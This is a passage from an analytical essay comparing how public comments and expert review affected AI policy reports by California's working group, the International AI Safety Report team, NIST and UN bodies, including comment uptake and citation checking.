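CDT also cited press reports from March and April 2025 that Google had broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on significant new models. The final text doesn't discuss this episode. It says "only time will bear out" whether companies' public declarations lead to real accountability, although by June there was already some evidence about Google.

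None of the six submissions reports a wrong citation or a miscopied number, and none mentions that the choice of transparency figures is one-sided. Bommasani and colleagues call leading developers "extremely opaque on critical topics" and quote low scores from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. For instance, developers averaged 15 percent on disclosing a model's downstream impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't give the overall average, which rose from 37 of 100 indicators in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, as CDT reports in a footnote.

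The quoted scores are accurate, and 58 is not impressive. But the overall figures would have shown legislators that disclosure had improved within seven months. The draft presumably used the same scores, since the index came out a year earlier. CDT wants mandatory disclosure and had little reason to object to evidence that supports it. The App Association had more reason to object, but its letter doesn't mention the index.

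### The First Amendment: a position that carried evidence

One request can be traced from the draft to the final text. According to CDT, the draft acknowledged that mandatory transparency could conflict with privacy, security, intellectual property and trade secrets, and innovation. It also acknowledged the danger of "transparency washing", or disclosure that changes nothing. CDT added that such mandates "may also need to contend with the First Amendment".

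CDT explained that American courts treat a requirement to "speak a particular message" as compelled speech and generally apply their strictest form of review to it, though they are more lenient towards some kinds of mandatory disclosure. CDT cited a 2024 federal appeals decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, as an example of recent cases that questioned California's transparency laws. It asked the authors to make clear that their recommendations were consistent with this case law and urged policymakers to write disclosure rules that could survive a legal challenge.

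The final text lists "expression (reporting obligations may compel speech)" among the interests that may conflict with transparency. Its new paragraph on "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures adds that a mandate is more likely to survive if it isn't "unduly burdensome".

CDT's request exposed a false assumption in the draft, although it looks like a position because CDT wanted policymakers to write their rules in a certain way. The draft had weighed the costs and benefits of disclosure as if California could require whatever its legislature found useful. Court decisions show that it can't, although they don't settle whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its costs. CDT had a reason to raise the problem because it supported mandatory transparency, and a disclosure law would have no effect if a court struck it down.

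The final report adopted the point in a milder form. CDT had asked for an acknowledgment that compelled speech generally faces the strictest review, but the report explains only what makes a mandate more likely to survive. A legislator who relies on this explanation will probably underestimate the legal risk.

The timing makes public comment a more likely explanation for the addition than the alternatives. *X Corp. v. Bonta* was older than the draft, so the authors weren't reacting to a new ruling. Eight of the 24 expert reviewers listed a law school as their affiliation, but the published draft still lacked the point, so either none of them raised it or the authors didn't act on it. That makes it less likely that the authors would have added it unprompted a few weeks later. CDT's comment may not have been the only prompt, since company lawyers often raise the point and another respondent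 could have done so too.

### Eight requests in the final text

| Request | Result in the final text | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge First Amendment limits (CDT) | Adopted, in milder form | Other respondents; lawyers on the team |
| Warn against shielding AI companies from liability (LawAI) | Partly adopted: a footnote separates such proposals from protection for researchers | Public debate about these proposals |
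| Stress the updating of thresholds (LawAI) | Partly adopted: more emphasis, but no methods | Many respondents asked; the draft already made the point |
| Discuss the wider benefits of open models (AI Alliance) | Partly adopted: a fuller passage, still in the transparency chapter | Many respondents discussed open models |
| Disclose how developers judge their own safeguards (CDT) | Partly adopted: a sentence on safety cases | Other respondents mentioned safety cases |
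| Tie insurance to liability (LawAI) | Not visible | SB 1047 had focused on liability, and the authors took no side on legislation |
| Describe California's whistleblower law (LawAI) | Not visible | Oversight or lack of time |
| Require disclosure at regular intervals (CDT) | Not visible | The authors may have left such details to legislators |

Eight requests are far too few to show whether industry or campaign groups have more success, but they do show that a precise correction can fail where a broad suggestion succeeds. Two of the three requests with no visible result, on insurance and the whistleblower law, were specific corrections with replacement text. In its submissions on liability and whistleblowers, LawAI proposed new wording for five passages, but the final report uses none of it.

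The authors may have left the insurance sentence alone because tying insurance to liability would have moved them closer to one side of a legislative dispute. That reason is less likely to explain why they didn't describe the whistleblower law, since doing so would have taken one sentence and committed them to no position.

LawAI wanted the report to warn that safe harbours protecting AI companies from lawsuits in return for light obligations, such as publishing information, would weaken the companies' incentive to prevent harm. The footnote distinguishes the two kinds of protection but gives no such warning. A later chapter of the final report suggests that adverse event reporting may work better with "safe harbors or other incentives to report". It recommends that developers be among those required to report, so this safe harbour would presumably protect them. The final report therefore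 still uses the term in both senses, and the footnote covers only one.

LawAI asked the authors to emphasise that thresholds need updating and to explain how a law could provide for it. Its suggestions included regular reviews, a competent body to make the changes, and a purpose clause to limit how far later updates could extend the law's scope. The final text says that policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. It doesn't describe any of the methods LawAI suggested, which would have answered the worry that an agency might gradually widen a law's reach.

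The AI Alliance had complained that the draft considered open models only in the "narrow context" of transparency. The final text describes their benefits for innovation, competition, privacy and science, based partly on a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The Alliance had recommended that report, and many other respondents had mentioned it.

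On one point, the final text is also more accurate than the AI Alliance's comment. The Alliance wrote that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models, but Bommasani and colleagues add that the exemption from transparency duties doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Copying the Alliance's statement without checking it would have added an error to the report.

CDT's request about internal governance led at most to a small addition. CDT wanted developers to disclose how they assess their safeguards, how they decide a model is safe enough to release and how they plan to respond if serious risks materialise. The final text adds that developers should be open about their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case can explain the safeguard assessment and the release decision, but it needn't include a response plan.

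CDT asked for scheduled reports in addition to those that accompany major releases. It noted that developers increasingly release small updates, each too minor for a new system card, which together can change a model and its risks considerably. The authors could have checked this observation too. The final text proposes periodic reports only from companies that host models, and only on how widely people use those models.

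## Review rounds of the International AI Safety Report

Drafts of the International AI Safety Report circulate privately, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished editions, as they could with the draft that California's working group published. Five editions came out between May 2024 and February 2026: an interim report, two full reports and two short updates. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired all of them. The UK government commissioned the series after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

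The two projects draw on some of the same people. The team for the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's first two authors. Its informal reviewers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of California's three co-leads, and its civil society reviewers include LawAI. A mistaken belief common in this group could therefore go unchallenged in both processes.

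### From first draft to noted dissent

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles and procedures for the interim report and the first full report. Bengio and colleagues describe the review of the 2026 edition in a short passage of their own. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

1. The Chair settles the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
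2. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts.
3. A consolidated draft goes to the senior advisers, to invited companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominees of governments and international bodies.
4. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
5. The writers and the Chair consider all the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".
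6. The Chair looks for consensus among panel members and decides where they can't agree.
7. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The 2024 rules don't mention companies or civil society groups, and the 2026 passage doesn't mention noted dissent, so it isn't certain that any single edition went through all seven steps.

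The Expert Advisory Panel is closer to stakeholder review than to expert review, because governments choose most of its members. Many are professors, but *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also lists officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. After publication, members "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

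The panel and the senior advisers also help shape the text they later review. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the panel for first shaping the scope and then commenting on the full draft. The senior advisers give the writers direction before reviewing the result. Neither group would count as independent under the EPA handbook's rule, because both advised on the document while the team was developing it.

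The outside specialists who read early drafts come closest to being independent expert reviewers. They are probably among the roughly 70 informal reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues name in 2026, though the list doesn't show who read which chapter. At least three of the 70, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, had been writers on the 2025 report. Five of the 30 organisations on the civil society list, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had somebody on the writing team.

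Neither account includes a requirement that the writers answer comments. There is no public comment stage and no review editor, a person outside the author team who checks that each substantive comment got proper consideration. A UK government press release nevertheless described the 2024 principles as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has review editors and publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* also names the IPCC as the inspiration.

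The team doesn't appear to have published any comments or replies. The UK government's web pages for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), offer the reports and translated summaries but no file of comments or replies. Later material moved to the project's own website, so such a file could have appeared only there, but the reports' descriptions of the review process don't mention one either.

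Under the 2024 principles, the process should be "open and publicly known", and the UK government still advertises "openness of process" on the page that introduces them. The steps of the process are public, but the reviewers' comments and what the writers did about them are not.

### More readers with each full report

The team had six months to produce the interim report. Bengio writes in a closing note that the short time forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope and left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". The team restricted input to the writers, the senior advisers and experts on particular sections, including a very few civil society organisations. The acknowledgements list five organisations, all based in the UK, including the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the secretariat. The team excluded representatives of private companies to avoid conflicts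 of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, came from Sony.

Keeping companies out protects a draft from pressure, but it also removes the readers most likely to notice an outdated description of their own product. Bengio seems to have accepted this. In the same note, he wrote that companies had driven most of the recent advances and had produced research on risk that the report cites. He asked companies and civil society to email evidence for the next edition. A government press release that month said this feedback would help the report keep pace with the technology.

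That invitation is the closest the series has come to public comment, because people could read a published text and write in about it. But Bengio addressed organisations rather than the general public, and he asked for new evidence, not corrections. The account of changes at the front of the 2025 report doesn't give the number of submissions or describe their contents.

After that, the lists of outside readers grew for the full reports. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) list far fewer. The table leaves out the panel and the senior advisers, who served on every edition.

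| Edition | Outside readers named | Named citation checker | Changes the team announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 5 organisations, 3 individuals | No | First edition |
| Full report, January 2025 | 19 civil society organisations, 14 companies, 7 others | No | More scientific rigour; open-weight models added; new structure for policymakers |
| First update, October 2025 | 5 individuals | Yes | New evidence on capabilities and risks |
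| Second update, November 2025 | 3 individuals | Yes | New evidence on safeguards and risk management |
| Full report, February 2026 | 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies, about 70 individuals | Yes | Narrower scope; scenarios and forecasts added |

All eight people who commented on the updates also informally reviewed the 2026 report. Reusing them saves time because they already know the material. But the US Office of Management and Budget advises against using the same reviewers for successive assessments, since a reviewer who accepted a claim in October is unlikely to question it in January.

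The lists may be incomplete. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations as contributors to the November update, which names no organisations among its reviewers. All four are on the list for the 2026 report, so the Australian page may have taken the names from that list, or the update may have had more reviewers than it lists.

Some absences among the reviewers matter for accuracy. OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report but not the 2025 one. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list. The United States had a nominee on the panel in 2025 but isn't listed among the nominating governments in 2026, and no reason is given. American companies still read the draft, so the report kept its best-informed readers on American models, but it may have lost one who knew federal policy from the inside.

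### One dissenter, two notes

The interim report's "Differing views" section contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee on a panel of more than 30 people. In the first, he objects that the general tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that the report describes the future of AI as open, but fears that its language could still convince policymakers that the outlook is bleak whatever they do. In the second, he asks future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to cover the use of human rights assessments before developers build or deploy a system. He calls the omission of rights assessments significant.

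The first note is about emphasis and the second is about scope, so both express positions rather than claims that a particular sentence is false. Seoighe may have raised factual mistakes as well, but the writers could have corrected those without a note. A dissent procedure is almost bound to collect positions, because disagreements about tone can't be settled by looking something up and have to end in a compromise or a footnote.

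The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section for dissenting views. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes, so a missing section doesn't show that everybody agreed. A lack of notes wouldn't show it either, because the writers may have revised the text until the objectors were satisfied, or a nominee may have preferred not to put a government's disagreement in print. Seoighe stayed on the panel for the 2025 report, whose contents page has no heading for human rights assessments, so he may have decided that one note was enough.

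Bengio and colleagues state in 2026 that the panel "provided technical feedback only", so its silence shouldn't be read as endorsement either. Official publicity has been less careful about the panel's role. According to the government's page on the interim report, the panel oversaw the work. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the report as "backed by" the panel. The version PR Newswire distributed adds that more than 100 independent experts wrote the report, but the report itself credits a writing team of just over 30, with guidance from the rest.

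### Claims that changed between editions

Bengio writes in his 2025 foreword that the contributors worked to "further improve the scientific rigour of all sections" after the interim report. This implies that some passages had been weaker than he wanted, but he doesn't identify them. The 2026 report opens with a list of key developments since the previous edition, but the items all describe events in AI or its governance, and none corrects the earlier text.

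Readers who compare the editions can find claims that changed, but they usually can't tell why. In November 2025, the second update reported that "at least 12 companies now have" frontier safety frameworks, which describe how developers will manage risks as their models become more capable. About ten weeks later, the 2026 report said that 12 companies "published or updated" such frameworks in 2025. Both statements may be true, since the second leaves out any company that had a framework but didn't issue or revise one that year. A reviewer may have pointed out that the first version was loose, or a writer may have rephrased it without thinking about the difference.

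The coding figures look more like a retreat, but they are compatible because they use different standards of success. According to the first update, AI systems succeed 50 percent of the time on some coding tasks that would take a person more than two hours. According to the 2026 report, AI agents can reliably handle some tasks that would take a human programmer roughly 30 minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Systems fail more often on longer tasks, so a stricter standard gives a shorter task length. But the press release for the 2026 report mentions tasks of "multiple hours" without giving the success rate. An official who reads only the release will form a much higher estimate of what these systems can be trusted to do.

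The second update to the International AI Safety Report correctly explains that three developers strengthened their safeguards because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that people could misuse the models to help create biological weapons. California's final report garbled Anthropic's reason for the same kind of decision, adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The update names only three outside commenters, so its accuracy on this point probably came more from careful drafting than from extra review.

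### The narrower scope of 2026

The largest change between editions is the 2026 report's narrower scope. Bengio writes that, "following extensive consultation", the team limited the report to emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 report had also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The sections on those four risks took up about 29 of that report's roughly 95 pages on risks.

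The 2026 report omits the 2025 section on bias because its scope changed, not because the section was wrong. The team's reasons concern usefulness. Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the United Nations' scientific panel, which he also co-chairs, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

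The omission would be an error about the evidence only if the 2026 report still claimed to cover all the main risks of AI, and the footnote makes clear that it doesn't. Only the report's remit changed, but an official who skips the footnote may conclude that biased decisions or data centres' energy use matter less than they did a year earlier.

Bengio's own statements show that the report's scope is a poor guide to the evidence. In 2024 he wanted the next report to cover the environment in more detail, and the 2025 report gave it 11 pages, but the 2026 report dropped it. The 2026 report also dropped the section on market concentration. Yet in an interview at the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

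The foreword doesn't say whom the team consulted. The chair had special advisers for a planning phase from February to July 2025, so the decision may date from then, before anyone had a draft to review. AI companies have an interest in how official reports treat copyright, and governments have views on bias, but nothing published indicates whether either group asked for these subjects to be dropped. If the team had released a short summary of the consultation, as California did for its comments, readers could see whether scientists, governments or companies had favoured the change.

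### Results that arrived after writing had closed

In this field a text can go out of date while reviewers are reading it. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025. In between, OpenAI published early test results in which its new model, o3, did much better than any previous model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front, in which he wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought o3's breakthrough on one test of abstract reasoning was out of reach. He advised readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

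A simple model shows the cost of a longer process. Suppose that results important enough to need such a note arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per month, and that *T* months pass between the end of writing and publication. The chance that at least one arrives in the gap is

P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−*λT*)

If one such result appears every three months on average, which is an invented rate, the chance that at least one appears during a 55-day gap is about 45 percent. Adding three months for public comment, without updating the facts afterwards, would raise it to about 80 percent. A team that updates its text after the comments come in can avoid much of this increase, but no outside reviewer will have checked the new text, as happened with the latest evidence in California.

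The Chair's note dealt with that problem well. Bengio left the reviewed text alone and put the new material in a separate, signed note, so readers could tell which parts had been reviewed. He also warned that the results came from the developer and that there was no public information about how o3 performed in practice. But the rest of the report still described an earlier state of the technology, and a reader who went straight to the chapter on cyberattacks would have missed the note.

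The team also responded by publishing more often. In the foreword to the first update, Bengio explains that AI moves too quickly for "a single yearly publication", since significant changes can occur within months or even weeks. Short updates reduce the delay, but they had far fewer named outside readers than the full reports.

### A separate check on citations

The 2026 report thanks José Luis León Medina, separately from the draft's reviewers, for help with "quality control and formatting of citations", and both updates also credit him. The acknowledgements of the interim and 2025 reports name nobody for this work, though a team member may have done it without separate credit.

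The EPA separates the two tasks in a similar way. This makes sense because specialists who read a chapter for its argument seldom check every footnote.

Which errors the check could catch depends on what "quality control" means here. It could mean making sure that every numbered reference exists, has the right authors and leads to the right document. That would catch a missing reference like the one to Wright and colleagues in the California report. It could also mean comparing each source with the sentence that cites it, which would catch misreported results as well. At ten minutes per citation, comparing 1,000 citations with their sources would take one person 167 hours, or about four working weeks. It is unclear from the acknowledgements which kind of check León Medina did, and neither kind would reveal that the report had left out an important contrary study.

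### Breadth against a visible record

Supporters of the process can point to its breadth and the writers' independence. Bengio stressed on his website that the interim report drew on more than 70 experts, including 26 senior advisers with widely differing views. The rules also protect against political pressure. The Chair has the final say on content, including the wording, so a government that dislikes a passage can ask for its objection to be printed but can't have the passage removed. Keeping drafts private may also help, because officials and company employees can admit weaknesses to the writers that they wouldn't put in a public letter.

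Outside critics have mostly criticized the report's scope. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the interim report with accomplishing a lot quickly, but noted its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The next edition added many reviewers, including Carnegie. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objected that the first full report dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. This objection is about what deserves attention, though it would be about evidence if the report had claimed that technical measures were sufficient.

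Another weakness is the lack of a visible record, which adding reviewers doesn't fix. According to the government's page on the 2025 report, industry and government had no influence over the content, and the writers included feedback from industry leaders "where needed". Taken literally, these claims conflict, since feedback that changes a text has influenced it. The first claim presumably means that no company or government could dictate the content. Readers have to take that on trust because they can't see any comments the writers rejected.

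The review could have been more open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports and finalise them after consulting an expert committee. If the International AI Safety Report also published drafts, outsiders could compare two versions of a chapter, as they can with California's report.

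Outsiders can currently establish who was invited to review drafts, roughly in what order, and who had final say over the text, but not how many factual mistakes reviewers found. Nor can they tell whether Anthropic's comments on a passage about Anthropic corrected a date or softened a criticism. Bengio thanks the company and civil society reviewers of the 2025 report for making it "more comprehensive" and doesn't mention accuracy, which is only weak evidence of what their comments changed.

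The finished text is easier to check than the review. The references carry an asterisk wherever an AI company published the source or employs at least half of a preprint's authors. For example, a highlight in the second update cites "tests" as showing that sophisticated attackers can still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The asterisks and a later graph caption show that the developers reported these figures themselves.

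## AI drafts by NIST and the United Nations

Both drafts of NIST's guidance document on AI misuse are public, as are several comment letters about them. Readers can therefore check whether a change requested in a letter appears in the revised text. They can't do this for the International AI Safety Report, because its drafts are private. Two United Nations bodies have also published AI reports since 2023, but there is less evidence of how outside comments affected them.

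The American document, NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance to help developers stop people from misusing their models, for instance to build weapons or break into computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency for measurement and technical standards, and its AI Safety Institute wrote the document. This institute is separate from the British body that once had the same name. The guidance is not a commissioned report, because the agency wrote it itself to recommend practices. But it also makes claims about what tests of AI models can show, and commenters can dispute those as they would in a commissioned report.

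### NIST's two drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credits feedback on the first draft from "more than 70" experts in industry, universities and civil society. That appears to be a count of people rather than letters, and one letter from Princeton University has four signatories.

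NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. A year later its web page still listed that draft as the current one, and NIST appears not to have published a final version. This may be partly because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out.

NIST lists five main changes between the drafts:

- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
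- two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cybersecurity
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do
- advice better suited to developers of open models
- advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores

As in California, the list doesn't describe any change as correcting a mistake. NIST wrote in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the second draft "includes changes based on the previous round of public comment", but didn't say which comments led to which changes.

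### Two changes that match comments

The clearest match concerns marginal risk, which is a difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

In a hypothetical test, 7 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 6 of 100 complete it with a search engine. A developer who reports only the first result makes the chatbot look responsible for the full 7 percent success rate, although it added just one percentage point over the search engine.

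In September 2024, four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked NIST to make marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, central to its advice on releasing models. They argued that anyone assessing whether language models help people make biological weapons must compare them with search engines and Wikipedia (Princeton CITP, 2024). The scope section of NIST's first draft doesn't mention marginal risk, but the same section in the second draft limits the guidance to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

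The first draft already told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other available tools. The second draft made that recommendation a principle for the whole document, but its recommendations on deployment, the part the Princeton researchers had singled out, don't use the term. The change comes close to an evidential correction, because blaming a model for danger that existed without it is an unsupported inference, but the first draft hadn't made that inference.

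The Princeton letter may not have caused the change. Marginal risk was a familiar idea by then, and the letter cites a February 2024 paper on it. That paper's first two authors are Sayash Kapoor, who signed the letter, and Rishi Bommasani, who later led the writing of the California report. NIST staff could easily have known the argument already or found it in another comment.

The second match concerns the limits of measurement. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked NIST to recognise that misuse risk can currently be measured only poorly, and to label recommended practices "aspirational" where technical guidance doesn't exist. The second draft describes methods for managing misuse risk as "still nascent" and adds a footnote acknowledging that some objectives "may be difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science".

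The request rested partly on a factual question, whether reliable tests exist. It also served the association's members, since companies can more easily ignore a practice labelled aspirational. NIST accepted the factual point but did not adopt the label. It also removed the word from its definitions. The first draft defined each objective as an "aspirational outcome", and the second calls it a "target outcome". NIST's admission was not entirely new, because the first draft already had a chapter on seven difficulties in measuring misuse risk.

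Commenters' accounts of their influence need checking against both drafts. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timing across a model's life, which NIST "appropriately presents as an iterative process". The second draft does add a diagram that assigns each objective to stages of development, but the first draft had already called risk management iterative. The AI Alliance announced that NIST had adopted "many of our recommendations", but the announcement named none of them. Advocacy groups have a reason to advertise their influence, and NIST published nothing that would confirm or refute these claims.

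### What NIST's list leaves out

The second draft also made a substantial change that NIST doesn't list. The first draft advised developers to decide what level of risk they would consider unacceptable for each way a malicious person might misuse the model. The second instead advised them to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities and to consider the company's "risk tolerances".

In the second round of comments, the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring the risk. This would largely restore what the first draft had contained. The order matters because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the test results can choose one that its model passes. NIST was free to change its position on recommending thresholds, but readers of its list wouldn't know that it had done so or who had persuaded it.

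NIST did not clearly respond to other requests. Princeton CITP argued that many of the most significant threats would come from AI agents, meaning systems that take actions over time, and not from models used on their own, and it asked NIST to include agents in safety testing. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, made a related request in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) about networks of several AI systems, through which misuse could spread. None of the second draft's seven objectives mentions agents, so if NIST responded to these requests, it did so in the later appendices. Princeton's argument was partly a forecast that NIST couldn't have checked in 2024, but NIST could have briefly explained whether its staff disagreed or thought the existing advice already covered agents.

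A wrong citation also remained after the first round. Both drafts cite the law behind NIST's AI work as part of title 14 of the United States Code, which covers the Coast Guard, instead of title 15. The error does little harm, and anyone who looked up the reference could have found it. Either none of the more than 70 experts reported it, or one did and NIST overlooked it.

The effect of the second round of comments is unknown because there is no later draft. In that round, a consortium of engineering biologists asked NIST to better characterise the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools (EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document*, 2025). The second draft acknowledges that people can misuse smaller, specialised models, but it leaves many of them out. The consortium's members probably know more about these tools than most AI researchers, so their response shows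 that a comment period can attract specialist advice.

### The UN advisory body's consultation

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI to examine how countries could cooperate on governing AI. It published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Unlike NIST's guidance, the report was commissioned.

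The advisory body invited anyone to comment on the interim report through a form. The form, reproduced in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, asked for feedback on each section and limited each answer to 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words. Commenters could tie a criticism to a passage more easily than on California's form, which asked five broad questions. However, 500 words leave little room to explain why a study undermines a claim.

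The institute objected that the draft was too favourable to openness in AI, the practice of letting others freely use and modify models. It used the form well, listing the paragraphs and figures it had in mind and citing two studies from 2023 and 2024, so an author could have checked each paragraph against them. But it didn't claim that any particular sentence was false. It mainly wanted a change of emphasis, with a "more nuanced and critical outlook" throughout the report.

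*Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Davies, 2024) was more plainly a position statement. It focused on the institutions needed to carry out the draft's first guiding principle, that AI should be "governed inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". A UN summary of the final report also describes "light institutional mechanisms" to foster inclusive arrangements. Davies's response may have contributed to this, but inclusiveness was already a principle in the draft, and the advisory body might have developed it anyway.

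The consultation was much larger than California's. According to the United Nations, it involved more than 2,000 participants, over 50 sessions across all regions and 18 detailed discussions with experts. It also drew more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Wide participation matters for a body that claims to speak for countries with little AI industry of their own, but these totals don't show how many participants reported factual mistakes or how many mistakes the authors corrected.

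To see how the final report handled the objection about openness, a reader would have to find the institute's submission and compare the passages it lists with the report. The cause of any change would be as uncertain as in California.

### A preliminary report with no outside review described

The advisory body's proposals included a permanent scientific panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Their preliminary report came out on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 July.

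The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its process only briefly, mentioning a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual meetings. It doesn't mention any reviewers from outside the Panel. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that this consultation had not yet happened. Members may have shown passages to colleagues, since the United Nations' *FAQ* allows them to consult outside experts informally, but there is no published list of such readers. Three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies supported the secretariat, so they don't count as independent reviewers.

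The Panel's account of its process does not show that anyone outside the Panel verified its work. However, in a press release from the United Nations (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, described the realities set out in the report as "independently verified". He may have meant that the members are independent of governments and companies.

The references suggest that the report needed another check. Two entries on health applications in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one address must be wrong. The list includes the same OECD volume three times. In a passage on mental health, two references appear to be swapped. The report cites the American Psychiatric Association for a claim about Food and Drug Administration approvals, and cites that agency for a claim about how many psychologists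 use AI assistants.

These slips don't change the Panel's conclusions, but they make those conclusions harder for officials to verify. At ten minutes per entry, one person could have compared all 386 references with the text in about 64 hours. The Panel had little time for this before Geneva, and having forty busy scientists do it would have been a poor use of their time. The obvious solution would have been a separate citation checker, like the one the International AI Safety Report has credited since 2025.

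The Panel plans to publish short briefs on particular subjects and, according to the United Nations, its first comprehensive report in 2027. It has promised "structured consultations" with scientists in the meantime. In describing its next steps, the Panel doesn't mention a public draft of the 2027 report, a comment period or published replies. The preliminary report could serve as a draft for comment if the Panel asked readers for corrections and later listed what it had changed.

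### What the Panel's critics asked for

A week after the release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report in a Tech Policy Press article, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel. The researchers accept that the Panel's members are honest, but object that readers can't see how it chose its topics, handled disagreement or managed the interests of members and donors.

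The critics' most specific objection about evidence is that the Panel relies heavily on AI developers or organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Readers could test this by sorting the references by who produced them. The International AI Safety Report makes that easier by using asterisks, which the Panel's reference list lacks. One of the critics' examples is debatable, however, because the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving at long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests companies' models but doesn't develop its own.

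Other objections are matters of judgment. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms of existing systems and to laws already in force. They connect this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members. If the Panel published an explanation of how it ranked its topics, readers could judge whether those interests influenced the ranking, but no study could settle which ranking is right.

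The critique contains mistakes of its own. It quotes the report as stating that "no member endorses every point", but the report says that no member "is expected to endorse" every point. The misquotation turns permission to disagree into a claim that every member disagreed with something. The critique also wrongly states that neither the report nor the documents about the Panel's organisation address its independence from governments or industry. The report has a section on independence, which explains that members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The United Nations adds that members must disclose conflicts of interest and that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". These rules may still be too weak, and the report doesn't include the disclosures.

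The critics make five requests:

- a published method for weighing evidence, setting priorities and reaching decisions
- a record of deliberations, evidence submissions and "responses to expert feedback"
- a clear account of disagreements, with statements of how confident the Panel is
- published declarations of interests and donations, with a committee to manage conflicts
- pooled funding and a firm separation between the Panel and its secretariat

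The second request would let readers see what happened to an objection. If no outsiders reviewed the preliminary report, the request would have had little effect on it, because there would have been no feedback to answer. It matters more for 2027, when the Panel will have consulted other scientists. Neither the preliminary report nor the FAQ commits the Panel to answering critics, so a factual complaint like the one about developers' evidence could go unanswered even if it is correct.

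### Following one objection to its result

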